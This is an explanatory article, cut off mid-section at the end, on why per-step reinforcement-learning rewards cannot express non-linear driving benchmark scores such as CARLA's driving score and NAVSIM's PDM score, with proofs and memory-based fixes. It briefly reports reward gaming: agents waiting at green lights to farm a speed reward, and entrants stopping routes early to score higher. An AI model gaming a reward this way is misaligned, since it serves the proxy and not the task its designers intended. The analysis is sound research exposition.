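# Why per-step rewards cannot express non-linear performance scores, and how learned rewards try to close the gap

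## Per-step rewards and driving scores that are not sums

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The environment then moves to a new state. For a simulated car, the state might include the car's speed, its position in the lane and the vehicles around it, and the action might be a small change of steering, throttle or brake.

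The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The per-step reward is a single number that also depends only on the current state and action.

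A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, today usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. Running a policy for one episode, say one drive from start to destination, produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its per-step rewards, usually with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

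The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Traffic and most policies involve chance, so the same policy produces different trajectories on different runs. The agent therefore maximises the expected return, the average over all the trajectories its policy could produce.

Because the return is a sum, the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This relation, the Bellman equation, lets an algorithm evaluate a single action without waiting for the end of the drive. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small, limited steps, relies on such value estimates.

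### The two jobs of a reward

Qian, Weng and Tan (2023) point out in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function both guides the agent during training and defines which behaviour counts as correct.

A reward may define the task well but give the agent little to learn from, or the reverse. Suppose a car receives 1 for reaching its destination without a crash and 0 otherwise. This defines the task clearly, but an untrained car almost never arrives, so the agent gets almost no useful feedback. A denser reward, with small amounts for good speed and for staying in the lane, gives feedback at every step. The agent then maximises the sum of that feedback, which may not be the same as driving well.

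Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) ran into this in *CaRL* with the reward from Roach, a popular reinforcement-learning planner for the CARLA driving simulator. Roach's reward adds up separate terms for speed, position and orientation. Some agents learned to wait at green lights because the speed term gave full reward for standing still at a red light. Lights in CARLA are red for long periods and green for short ones, so an agent could wait through the green and collect more reward at the next red. In many training runs the agents eventually stopped doing this, though the final policies still slowed down when approaching a green light. The speed term is a sensible way to teach an agent to drive, but it is wrong as part of a definition of good driving.

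Engineers often have a separate score, a global performance metric by which they ultimately judge a policy. Three driving scores recur in this literature, and none is a plain sum over steps.

### CARLA's driving score

CARLA runs a public leaderboard on which driving agents follow predefined routes through simulated towns. The main metric for route i is

driving score = Rᵢ × Pᵢ

where Rᵢ is the percentage of the route completed and Pᵢ is a penalty that starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as infractions accumulate. The version in force is 2.1, which CARLA introduced in March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the penalty as

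Pᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ cⱼ·nⱼ)

where nⱼ counts the infractions of type j and cⱼ is a severity coefficient. Version 2.0 used a product instead: each infraction multiplied the penalty by a fixed factor, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* lists. Much published work still uses the older factors.

| Infraction | Coefficient in 2.1 (added in the denominator) | Factor in 2.0 (multiplied) |
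|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Scenario timeout | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Driving too slowly for the surrounding traffic also brings a penalty, which grows with the difference in speed. The car gets no credit for any part of the route it drives off-road.

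Take a car that completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light. Its penalty is 1/(1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 0.476, and its driving score is 80 × 0.476 = 38.1. Under version 2.0 the penalty would be 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 and the score 33.6. (The sample output on CARLA's own page shows a penalty of 0.8 for a single red light, which fits neither version.)

CARLA changed the formula because participants had found that they could score higher by stopping early. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once in every quarter of the route. Under version 2.0, finishing the route gives 100 × 0.60⁴ = 13.0, while stopping halfway gives 50 × 0.60² = 18.0. Under version 2.1, finishing gives 26.3 and stopping halfway gives 20.8. Finishing scores higher under version 2.1 at any steady rate of infractions, because if the car completes a fraction x of the route and infractions add k·x to the denominator,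 the score is proportional to x/(1 + k·x), which always rises with x.

The score is still far from linear. The CARLA team call the new penalty linear, which is true of the sum inside the denominator. On a completed route, the first collision with a vehicle lowers the score from 100 to 58.8, the second to 41.7 and the third to 32.3, which are drops of about 41, 17 and 9 points. If the car completes only half the route, the first collision lowers the score by about 21 points. The points lost to a collision therefore depend both on earlier collisions and on how far the car gets later. A per-step reward that subtracts the same amount for every collision cannot reproduce this.

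Route completion alone, unlike the full driving score, is a sum of small advances along the route, so a per-step reward can express it exactly. Jaeger and colleagues base their reward on route completion. At each step the agent receives the percentage of the route it has just covered, reduced for minor violations such as speeding, and a collision ends the episode with a small extra penalty. Finishing the route without any infraction gives both the highest possible total reward and the highest possible driving score.

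A reward and the driving score can share the same best behaviour and still rank imperfect behaviours differently. For example, suppose one car hits a vehicle 30% of the way along the route and then finishes it, while another stalls at the halfway point with no infractions. The first car gets the higher driving score, 58.8 to 50, but the second gets the higher total under Jaeger and colleagues' reward, 50 to 29, ignoring discounting. This difference is harmless for a policy that can drive perfectly, but no current policy does.

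### The PDM score

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic. A planner sees the sensor data from one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then drives the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. The score takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same kind of function to compare its own options:

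PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowR2A*, describe how the official scorer computes each term:

- NC (no at-fault collisions) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area at any moment, and 1 otherwise.
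- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if at any moment the car would have an at-fault collision within one second by holding its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 1 only if six measures of acceleration, jerk and turning stay within fixed bounds throughout.
- EP (ego progress) runs from 0 to 1 and compares the car's progress along the route with what the rule-based planner achieves in the same scene.

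A path that stays safe and comfortable and makes 80% of the reference progress scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.917. If the car clips a static object on the way, NC drops to 0.5, and TTC usually drops to 0 because the car was on course for the object a moment earlier. With TTC at 0 and progress and comfort unchanged, the score is 0.5 × (0 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.25. If even one corner of the car leaves the road, the score is 0, regardless of the rest of the path.

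The fraction on the right is linear in the three subscores, but it is not a sum over time steps. TTC and C are pass-or-fail tests over the whole four seconds, so one bad moment sets the term to 0 and a second has no further effect. Only progress accumulates step by step, but the scorer then divides it by a reference and caps the result at 1.

The weights seem to matter less than the structure. *NAVSIM* reports that the top three entries in its 2024 competition kept their places when all the weights were equal. The comfort term hardly separates planners at all. Li and colleagues attribute this to a known problem in the computation, which passes almost every candidate path. Nearly all the planners they compare score 100% on comfort. On the benchmark's filtered scenes, human drivers score about 95 out of 100, and a car that holds its speed and heading scores 22. The planner in *CLOVER* (Ang,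 Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores 94.5.

A second version of the benchmark uses an extended PDM score, which adds multipliers for driving direction and traffic lights and replaces the comfort term with a stricter test. It also adds weighted terms for lane keeping and consistency between successive plans. The score does not penalize any violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene.

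### The DAI 2020 competition score

The 2020 conference on Distributed Artificial Intelligence (DAI) held a driving competition in SMARTS, a simulator for traffic with many interacting vehicles. In the single-agent track, a car had to follow a long route through junctions and roundabouts as quickly and safely as possible. The call for participation from DAI (2020) names safety, time, control quality and distance travelled as the metrics, and promises repeated runs of each route with different random seeds. Qian and colleagues, who later used the competition to test LR4GPM, their method for learning rewards from a score, give the formula:

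score = α·A·(1 − B/Bmax) + β·(1 − C/Wroad) + γ·D/Lroute

Here A is the share of runs that finish without a critical infraction such as a crash, and B is the average time to finish, with Bmax the maximum. C is the average distance from the centre of the lane and Wroad is half the width of the road. D is the average distance driven along the route, whose length is Lroute. For the loop-shaped course that Qian and colleagues studied, the weights are α = 0.4, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. (This γ is a weight and has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

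Suppose 90% of runs finish cleanly, the average time is 40% of the maximum, the average distance from the lane centre is 20% of the half-width, and the car covers 95% of the route on average. The score is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.216 + 0.080 + 0.475 = 0.771.

The lane and distance terms are linear in their averages, but the first term multiplies safety by speed, so the value of driving faster depends on how safe the policy is. Cutting the average time from 40% to 30% of the maximum adds 0.036 to the score if nine runs in ten are clean, but only 0.020 if half of them are. Unlike the PDM score, the formula is also lenient toward critical infractions. A policy that commits one on every run still scores 0.6 if it covers the whole route in the middle of the lane.

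### Trajectory-level and average-based scores

The DAI score differs from the other two in the order of its operations. CARLA computes a driving score for each route and then takes the mean, and NAVSIM likewise averages the PDM scores of individual scenes. These are trajectory-level scores. The DAI formula first averages safety, time and the other quantities over many runs and only then combines them, which makes it an average-based score. Write G for the list of quantities measured on one trajectory, u for the function that combines them, and E for the average over trajectories:

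trajectory-level score = E[u(G)]

average-based score = u(E[G])

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the first criterion "expected scalarised returns" and the second "scalarised expected returns". Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) describe both in *It's a matter of timescale* and stress that they coincide when u is linear. In that case the order of averaging and combining makes no difference, and *AETDICE* (2026) notes that the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a weighted sum of the rewards at each step. When u is non-linear, the two criteria can favour different policies.

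CARLA's documentation warns that the overall driving score differs from the product of the overall completion and the overall penalty. For example, a car finishes one route but hits a pedestrian, so R = 100, P = 0.5 and the driving score is 50. On another route, it stops after 20% without an infraction and scores 20. The mean driving score is 35, but multiplying the average completion (60) by the average penalty (0.75) gives 45.

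The same mistake is easy to make with published PDM results, because papers print the average of each subscore next to the overall score. *S2Planner* (2026) cautions against putting those averages back into the formula. With the averages in Li and colleagues' comparison table, the formula gives 79.3 for UniAD, an older driving model, but the true score is 83.4. For Li and colleagues' own planner, it gives 91.2 instead of 92.8. The true scores are higher because a scene in which the car leaves the road tends to be one in which it also does badly on other terms, and multiplying the averages counts that scene more than once.

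The DAI score can reward an unsafe run because it averages safety and time across runs before combining them. Suppose a policy completes one clean run in 80% of the maximum time and another in 20%, but with a critical infraction. The averages are A = 0.5 and B/Bmax = 0.5, so the product of safety and speed is 0.25. Computed run by run, the clean run scores 0.2 and the other scores 0, for a mean of 0.10. The unsafe run raises the average-based score by lowering the average time.

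Which order is appropriate depends on who is affected by the outcome. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) illustrates the trajectory-level criterion with a patient, who goes through a course of treatment once and cares about that one result. Mertens and colleagues illustrate the average-based criterion with a company that processes large numbers of videos a day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay. By the same reasoning, a passenger cares more about the trajectory-level score of a trip than about a fleet's averages. The choice also affects training, because a single drive has a driving score as soon as it ends, whereas an average-based score exists only for a batch of drives, and each drive's contribution depends on the others.

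Qian and colleagues write the general form as ρ(E[ν(η)]), where ν turns a trajectory η into one or more numbers and ρ combines their averages. Their second test domain, computer network control, has the score log(throughput) − log(delay). In finance, the Sharpe ratio divides an investment's average return above a risk-free rate by the standard deviation of its returns, so it also combines averages non-linearly.

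Non-linearity within a single step does not cause this problem. The harm from a car crash rises steeply with the force of impact, but each impact happens at one moment, and a per-step reward can be any function of what happens at that moment. Mertens and colleagues use this example and add that many light bumps do not add up to one heavy crash. The problem arises when the non-linear function applies to totals. The *Practical Guide* points out that u(past + future) is in general different from u(past) + u(future), and the Bellman equation requires the two to be equal. Under CARLA's formula, on a completed route, a car that has already hit two vehicles loses 9 points for the next collision, while a car with a clean record loses 41, so the best way to drive through the same junction may differ between them. A policy whose only input is the road ahead cannot distinguish the two cases. A less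 obvious per-step reward sometimes solves the problem, but researchers have proved that for some scores no such reward exists.

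## Proofs that some scores have no equivalent per-step reward

Take a route with two legs of equal length. On the first leg, the car either hits another vehicle or drives cleanly. At the halfway point, it either drives on to the destination without further incident or gives up. A collision multiplies the score by 0.6, as in version 2.0 of CARLA's driving score. The four possible outcomes score as follows:

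| First leg | Completes the route | Gives up halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 50 |
| Collision | 60 | 30 |

If the state at the halfway point does not record whether a collision occurred, a per-step reward gives the same amount for driving the second leg in both rows. But the second leg adds 50 points to the score after a clean first leg and 30 after a collision, so no sum of these rewards can match the score in both rows. Discounting does not help, because it shrinks the second leg's reward by the same factor in both rows.

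An engineer may need only the right ranking, not the exact scores. A per-step reward can rank the four outcomes of a single drive correctly. For example, a reward of 1 for a clean first leg and 2 for driving the second gives totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in the same order as the scores of 100, 60, 50 and 30. But the agent maximises an average over many drives, and no per-step reward ranks all the averages correctly.

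Two cars each have a clean first leg half the time and remember whether it was clean. One drives the second leg only after a clean first leg, so its mean score is (100 + 30)/2 = 65. The other drives it only after a collision and averages (50 + 60)/2 = 55. Both cars have clean first legs equally often and drive the second leg equally often, so every per-step reward gives them the same expected return.

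Per-step rewards also fail to reproduce the score's ranking for cars without memory. A car that is equally likely to end in any of the four cells averages 60, the same as a car that always collides and always finishes. A reward that ties these two cars must give equal value to driving the first leg cleanly and finishing the second. It therefore also ties a car that drives cleanly and gives up, which scores 50, with one that collides and finishes, which scores 60.

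This holds only if the halfway state is the same in both rows. If the state records whether the collision happened, the reward can be 50 in one case and 30 in the other, and the sum matches the score exactly. Researchers call a state with this added memory an augmented state.

### Why logarithms do not rescue the sum

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so taking logarithms can turn a product score into a sum of per-step rewards. If the first leg gives a reward of log 50 when it is clean and log 30 when it is not, and the second leg gives log 2, the total equals the logarithm of the score in all four cells. Since the logarithm rises with the score, this reward also ranks single drives correctly.

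The problem again comes from averaging. Suppose one policy always scores 50, and another is equally likely to score 100 or 10. The second has a higher mean score (55 against 50) but a lower mean logarithm (3.45 against 3.91), the same as a policy that always scores about 32. An agent trained on logarithms would therefore choose the first policy, even though the second ranks higher on the benchmark. If neither the traffic nor the policy involved chance, maximizing the logarithm would also maximize the score.

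Taking the logarithm also does not work for every score. In version 2.1 of the driving score, the first three collisions with vehicles lower the logarithm by 0.53, 0.34 and 0.26, so the penalty for each collision still depends on the car's earlier infractions. The PDM score is 0 whenever the car leaves the drivable area, which makes its logarithm minus infinity.

Other transformations run into a more general obstacle. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare two per-step rewards that put all trajectories in the same order. Their Theorem 2 states that if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, the two returns G₁ and G₂ satisfy

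G₁ = b·G₂ + a, with b > 0

for every trajectory. Such a change of scale and starting point is called affine. It follows that if some quantity is already the return of a non-trivial per-step reward, its logarithm is not the return of any per-step reward. The same holds for exponentials, powers and the quadratic functions that economists use to model aversion to risk. CARLA's older penalty is a product of factors, which is the exponential of a sum of logarithms, so the result on exponentials comes closest to it. The match is not exact, since the theorem concerns discounted sums over endless trajectories and CARLA counts every infraction in full.

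The proof relies on how discounting weights successive steps. With γ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which sum to 2. Any number between 0 and 2 is the sum of some of these weights, because every number has a binary expansion. A trajectory can therefore divide its total weight between any two state-action pairs in any proportion. This creates many ties between trajectories, and two rewards that agree on all of them can differ only in scale and by an added constant. With γ = 1/3, by contrast, the first step has weight 1 and all later steps together have 0.5, so no trajectory can divide its weight evenly between two pairs.

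Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs the condition on γ, but some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose γ = 0.1 and three actions give rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The earliest difference between two trajectories then outweighs all later differences, so changing the middle reward from 1 to 2 preserves the order of all trajectories, even though the change is not affine. This hardly matters in practice because engineers usually set γ to 0.9 or more.

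A more important condition is that the theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including ones that cannot occur in a given environment. Skalse and Abate point out that in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the return can be transformed in any way because each state identifies the whole history, like the halfway state that records the collision. They do not consider this a practical workaround, because writing the transformed reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that reward would not carry over to another one.

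### The coin flip: a score that no function of whole drives can match

An average-based score can be harder to express than a trajectory-level one. Consider the score

A × (1 − b)

where A is the share of drives that finish cleanly and b is the average time as a share of the maximum. It is a simplified version of the first term of the DAI 2020 score. At the start of each drive, the car chooses between a slow, safe road and a fast, risky one.

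| Policy | A | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the slow road | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| Always the fast road | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Coin flip between them | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

For any per-step reward, the expected return of the coin flip is the mean of the expected returns of the other two policies, so it cannot be higher than both. The score ranks the coin flip above both, so no per-step reward ranks the three policies correctly.

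Unlike the two-leg argument, this one holds whatever information the state or the reward includes. Even if the reward is a function of the entire drive, including every past collision and every second of delay, the expected value for the coin flip is still the mean of the other two. Making the reward depend on the full history therefore fixes the two-leg example but not this one.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) uses a threshold to prove that some scores have no equivalent per-step reward. Suppose a policy must produce a certain trajectory with probability at least 0.5, and exceeding 0.5 earns nothing extra. A step function applied to an expected return can express this, but a function of trajectories cannot, because if it gives that trajectory a higher value than the others, raising the probability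 further always raises the expected value. A rule that at least 95% of a fleet's trips must end without a collision, with no credit for doing better, has the same form.

*AETDICE* gives a small example in which the best choice depends on whether the score is applied to each trajectory or to the average returns, and a weighted sum of the returns singles out neither choice. The agent chooses one of three actions, and the score is the sum of the logarithms of two returns, which ranks outcomes by their product. Returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) reproduce the published values. If the score applies to each trajectory, the balanced action is best, with a product of 16 against 9 for the other two. If it applies to the averages, an even mixture of the two lopsided actions is best, because their average is (5, 5) and the product is 25. A weighted sum ranks one of the lopsided actions highest, or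 ties them for first when the weights are equal, so it never selects the balanced one.

The coin flip draws on an older result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved in the 1940s that preferences between gambles can be represented by the expected value of some function of the outcomes if and only if they satisfy four axioms. One of these, independence, implies that someone who is indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent between either one and a coin flip over the two. The score A × (1 − b) violates this condition. Subramani and colleagues ask whether objectives that break the axioms are reasonable or flawed.

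The complaint is partly fair for this score, since the coin flip doesn't make any single drive both safer and faster. But preferring mixtures is natural for some goals, such as spreading a fleet's cars evenly over several roads.

### Only weighted sums reduce several rewards to one

The other main theorem in Skalse and Abate's paper covers average-based scores in general. Start with k per-step rewards R₁, …, Rₖ, for example one for clean arrival and one for time. Their expected returns are J₁, …, Jₖ, and an objective ranks policies by these k numbers in any way at all. Theorem 1 says that if a single per-step reward ranks all policies in the same order, then so does

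R = w₁·R₁ + … + wₖ·Rₖ

for some fixed weights. The single reward must work in the same environment with the same discount factor, and "all policies" includes those that choose actions at random.

Whether a single per-step reward can express a score depends on how the score ranks policies, not on whether its formula is linear. For example, log(J₁ + J₂) is non-linear but ranks policies exactly as J₁ + J₂ does, so a single reward can express it. No single per-step reward ranks policies as A × (1 − b) does.

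The proof uses how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected return of any reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. If two policies tie on all of J₁, …, Jₖ, the objective ranks them equally, so any equivalent single reward must give them equal returns too. Skalse and Abate show that the available policies vary in enough directions to apply a fact from linear algebra: a linear function that stays constant whenever k others do must be a weighted sum of those k.

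The theorem rules out several objectives that engineers might well want:

- maximising the worst of several returns
- putting safety strictly first and using speed only to break ties
- maximising speed once safety reaches a set level
- counting how many returns reach their thresholds

Each has exceptions, but they are trivial. For instance, maximising the worst return is the same as maximising a single return if that return is the lowest under every policy.

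More elaborate per-step rewards do not remove this limit. Mertens and colleagues discuss successor features, a method that describes each step by a list of features and makes the reward a weighted sum of them. With one feature for every state, the method can represent any reward that depends on the state. It still cannot represent a non-linear score of totals in general, because it can only take weighted sums of the features' totals over time.

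### Sets of acceptable policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper, starts from the behaviour a designer wants rather than from a score, and studies whether a reward can convey it. The designer can state the task as a set of acceptable policies, an order of preference over policies, or an order of preference over trajectories of a fixed length. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the highest expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. It expresses an order if the returns rank the policies or trajectories in that order. The paper proves (Theorem 4.1) that for each kind of task, there is an environment and a task that no per-step reward expresses.

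The example behind the theorem has two states and two actions, which gives four deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in the same state. Policy 12 takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and the others are named the same way. The designer accepts 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22, so the agent must use each action in exactly one state.

Suppose the agent passes through both states whatever it does. If 12 and 21 are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in the first state, and both are optimal in the second. Any combination of optimal actions is itself optimal, so 11 and 22 are optimal too. Relaxing the requirement, so that 12 and 21 only have to beat the other two without being equally good, does not help. If the actions do not affect which states come up, each policy's value V is one amount from the first state plus one from the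 second, and so

V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22)

The two policies on the left side of the equation therefore cannot both beat the two on the right. The two-leg route violates the same equation, since 100 + 30 is not 50 + 60. A traffic rule that lets a car keep left everywhere or right everywhere, but not switch, has the same structure.

The same example proves the result for the other two kinds of task. A set of acceptable policies is an ordering with two ranks, acceptable and unacceptable, and the four policies correspond to four two-step trajectories that no sum of rewards can separate as the task requires.

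Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment, deterministic policies and deterministic rewards, and they do not consider whether the agent can learn from the reward. They treat the discount factor as part of the environment, but no reward would express their example even if the designer could choose the discount factor or the transition probabilities. In another of their counterexamples, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can separate these policies, but this is less troubling because few designers would want to separate them.

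To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share with a match fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The problem therefore extends beyond a single contrived example, but the sets were random rather than derived from driving scores, so the experiment does not show how often the problem affects real benchmarks.

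The paper also shows that an algorithm can find a suitable reward, or establish that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm looks for a reward that makes them all equally good and better than every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single state. This search is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Checking these neighbouring policies is enough because a series of single-state improvements can turn any policy into an optimal one.

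For driving, the test is mainly of theoretical interest because it needs exact transition probabilities and an explicit list of policies, and a driving simulator provides neither in usable form. A related theorem, which matters more in practice, shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A reward that suits one town can therefore fail in another, even when the designer wants the same thing in both.

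*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) overstates the 2021 theorem in an informal restatement, which says that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no per-step reward expresses. The original theorem shows only that some finite environments have such a set. An environment with a single state has none, because a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses any set.

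### What a per-step reward can still do

All these proofs require a reward to reproduce a whole ranking, or to separate every acceptable policy from every unacceptable one. There is little difficulty if the aim is only to make one chosen policy optimal. Skalse and Abate show that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state (a stationary policy), some reward makes it optimal. That reward is 0 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise.

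To write this reward, however, one must already know the policy. A designer who had it could simply install it in the car.

Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter test, as do Subramani and colleagues, because training in complex environments almost never finds the best policy. It produces a series of imperfect policies, and the reward must rank them correctly for more reward to mean a better score. The test also fails a reward that misorders two nearly equal policies. None of the theorems establishes how much score an agent loses by training on the best available approximation, and Skalse and Abate list bounding that loss as future work.

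The guarantee for a single policy also requires that the best policy be stationary, and here the two versions of CARLA's score differ. Under version 2.0, past infractions scale every option equally, so the best choice from here on does not depend on them. Under version 2.1, it can. Suppose a car has completed 70% of its route and can finish only by hitting one more vehicle:

| Record so far | Version | Score if it stops | Score if it finishes |
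|---|---|---|---|
| No collisions | 2.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| Two collisions with vehicles | 2.0 | 25.2 | 21.6 |
| No collisions | 2.1 | 70.0 | 58.8 |
| Two collisions with vehicles | 2.1 | 29.2 | 32.3 |

Stopping is better in both cases under version 2.0. Under version 2.1, the car should stop if its record is clean and finish if it has already had two collisions. If the state does not include the record, a per-step reward can at most make stopping and finishing equally good, so it cannot make this behaviour strictly better than every alternative.

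The best policy may also have to be random, as in the coin flip. Every per-step reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so none makes a random policy the only optimal one. Skalse and Abate give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where no per-step reward makes playing the three moves with equal probability the only optimal policy.

### The gradient of the score as a reward

For an average-based score, a more systematic construction uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each average changes. At the coin flip, A = 0.6 and b = 0.4. A small increase in A raises A × (1 − b) at a rate of 1 − b = 0.6, and one in b lowers it at a rate of A = 0.6. These rates give an ordinary reward of 0.6 for a clean finish, minus 0.6 times the share of the maximum time used.

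The policy with the best score is also optimal under the reward built this way, as long as the score is smooth and the agent can mix policies. If another policy had a higher expected return, choosing it on a small fraction of drives would raise the score, so the original policy would not have been the best.

In the example, this guarantee is weak. The slow road has an expected return of 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.12. The fast road's is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.12, and the coin flip's is also 0.12. Because the returns are equal, an agent that maximises this reward may well settle on a policy that scores 0.27 instead of 0.36. Calculating the reward also required A and b at the best policy, which nobody knows before solving the problem.

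*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies problems in which the aim is to minimise a convex (bowl-shaped) function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. This is the same as maximising a concave score, which curves downwards. The paper proves in Lemma 1 that for some of these problems, no fixed per-step reward has exactly the same set of optimal policies. For example, if an agent should explore by spreading its visits as evenly as possible, its best policy may have to be random, while any fixed reward has a deterministic optimum.

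Their solution is to let the reward change during training. Recomputing the gradient at each new policy is an obvious way to do this, but in the driving example it makes the agent switch back and forth between the slow road and the fast road, which both score 0.27. The gradient at the slow road gives a reward of 0.3 for a clean finish minus 0.9 times the time share. Under this reward, the fast road does better, with 0 against −0.36 for the slow road. At the fast road, the weights become 0.9 and 0.3, and the slow road does better, with 0.60 against 0.24.

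Zahavy and colleagues instead compute the gradient at the average of all policies so far. In the example, after one round on each road, the average is the coin flip, which scores 0.36. A third round on either road shifts the average to two-thirds and one-third, which scores 0.35, and the next reward then favours the other road. The swings shrink with each round. In general, with suitable algorithms, the result after K rounds falls short of the best possible value by an amount at most proportional to 1/√K. The method returns the average, not the last policy. One way to use the average is to pick one of the K policies at random before each drive.

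Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can do the training in each round, because within a round the reward is an ordinary per-step reward. Calculating the next round's reward is difficult because it requires a gradient that depends on how often the agent visits each state. The algorithm has to estimate those frequencies from samples, and Zahavy and colleagues leave that estimate out of their main bounds.

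The guarantee also requires a concave score. The product A × (1 − b) is not concave, but its logarithm, log A + log(1 − b), is concave and ranks policies in the same order because it is applied after the averaging. The full DAI score adds lane-position and distance terms to this product, and in general no transformation that preserves the ranking makes it concave. For non-concave scores, the method still produces a policy and an upper bound on the best possible score, but the policy's score may be far below that bound.

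## Proofs about what memory and several rewards can repair

The two-leg route defeats a per-step reward only if the state leaves out the earlier collision. If the state records progress and infractions so far, the simulator can calculate at every step what the car would score if the drive ended there. The reward for the step can then be the change in this running score. Suppose a car covers the first half of the route cleanly, hits another vehicle at the halfway point and then finishes, with a factor of 0.6 for the collision and no discounting:

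| Event | Running score afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean first half | 50 | +50 |
| Collision | 30 | −20 |
| Second half | 60 | +30 |

The rewards add up to 60, the final score. The sum always equals the final score because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* that the construction works for any function of the numbers that a trajectory produces. For every policy, the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected score, so the reward also ranks imperfect policies correctly. This is the strict test that Skalse and Abate prefer.

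In the worst case, the memory has to hold everything that has happened, so it grows with the length of the drive. Usually a few numbers are enough. If the score is a product, the agent has to remember only the product so far. For the main part of CARLA's version 2.1 score, it needs the percentage completed and the weighted count of infractions.

This method also works when the PDM score is zero, where the logarithm is undefined. A path begins with a running score of (5 + 2)/12 = 0.583 because it has broken no rule and made no progress. At 60% of the reference progress, the running score is 0.833. If the car then leaves the road, it receives a reward of −0.833 and zero reward afterwards. The rewards add up to the final score minus 0.583, and subtracting this constant does not change the ranking of paths.

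*AETDICE* applies the same construction to several scores at once. If F turns the totals of a trajectory into a list of scores, the reward at each step is

F(totals so far + new amounts) − F(totals so far)

which is a vector reward with one entry for each score. Some earlier methods kept the same memory but paid out the whole score at the end of the episode. Paying the changes as they happen gives the agent feedback much sooner.

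An agent also loses nothing by remembering only the running total of reward instead of the full history. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for any policy that uses the full history, there is one that uses only the current state and the running total and produces the same distribution of states and totals.

Nägele and colleagues tested their construction with PPO. In a simulated spacecraft landing, they penalised the highest speed reached during the descent, which is not a sum over steps. Agents with the added memory consistently balanced top speed against their other goals better than agents penalised for squared speed at every step.

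Their second experiment, in which agents traded 11 stock-market sector indices, was less encouraging. The score was the Sharpe ratio of the daily returns within one run. On the training years, agents rewarded with changes in the exact ratio averaged 13.3, against 10.5 for agents trained on a standard per-step approximation. On the later test years, the averages were 0.51 and 0.53 respectively, with no significant difference. The exact reward raised the score on the training years, but the agents had overfitted to those years.

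### What discounting does to the sum

With discounting, the changes no longer add up to the score, and the error can be large. Suppose a car on a 1,000-step route covers 0.1% of it per step and hits another vehicle after 10% of the route. The running score drops from 10 to 6, and every later step adds 0.06 instead of 0.10. The collision therefore lowers the final score by 40 points, 4 immediately and 36 over the remaining 900 steps. With γ = 0.99, an agent values those 36 points at only about 4 when the collision happens, so it treats the collision as a loss of about 8 points instead of 40.

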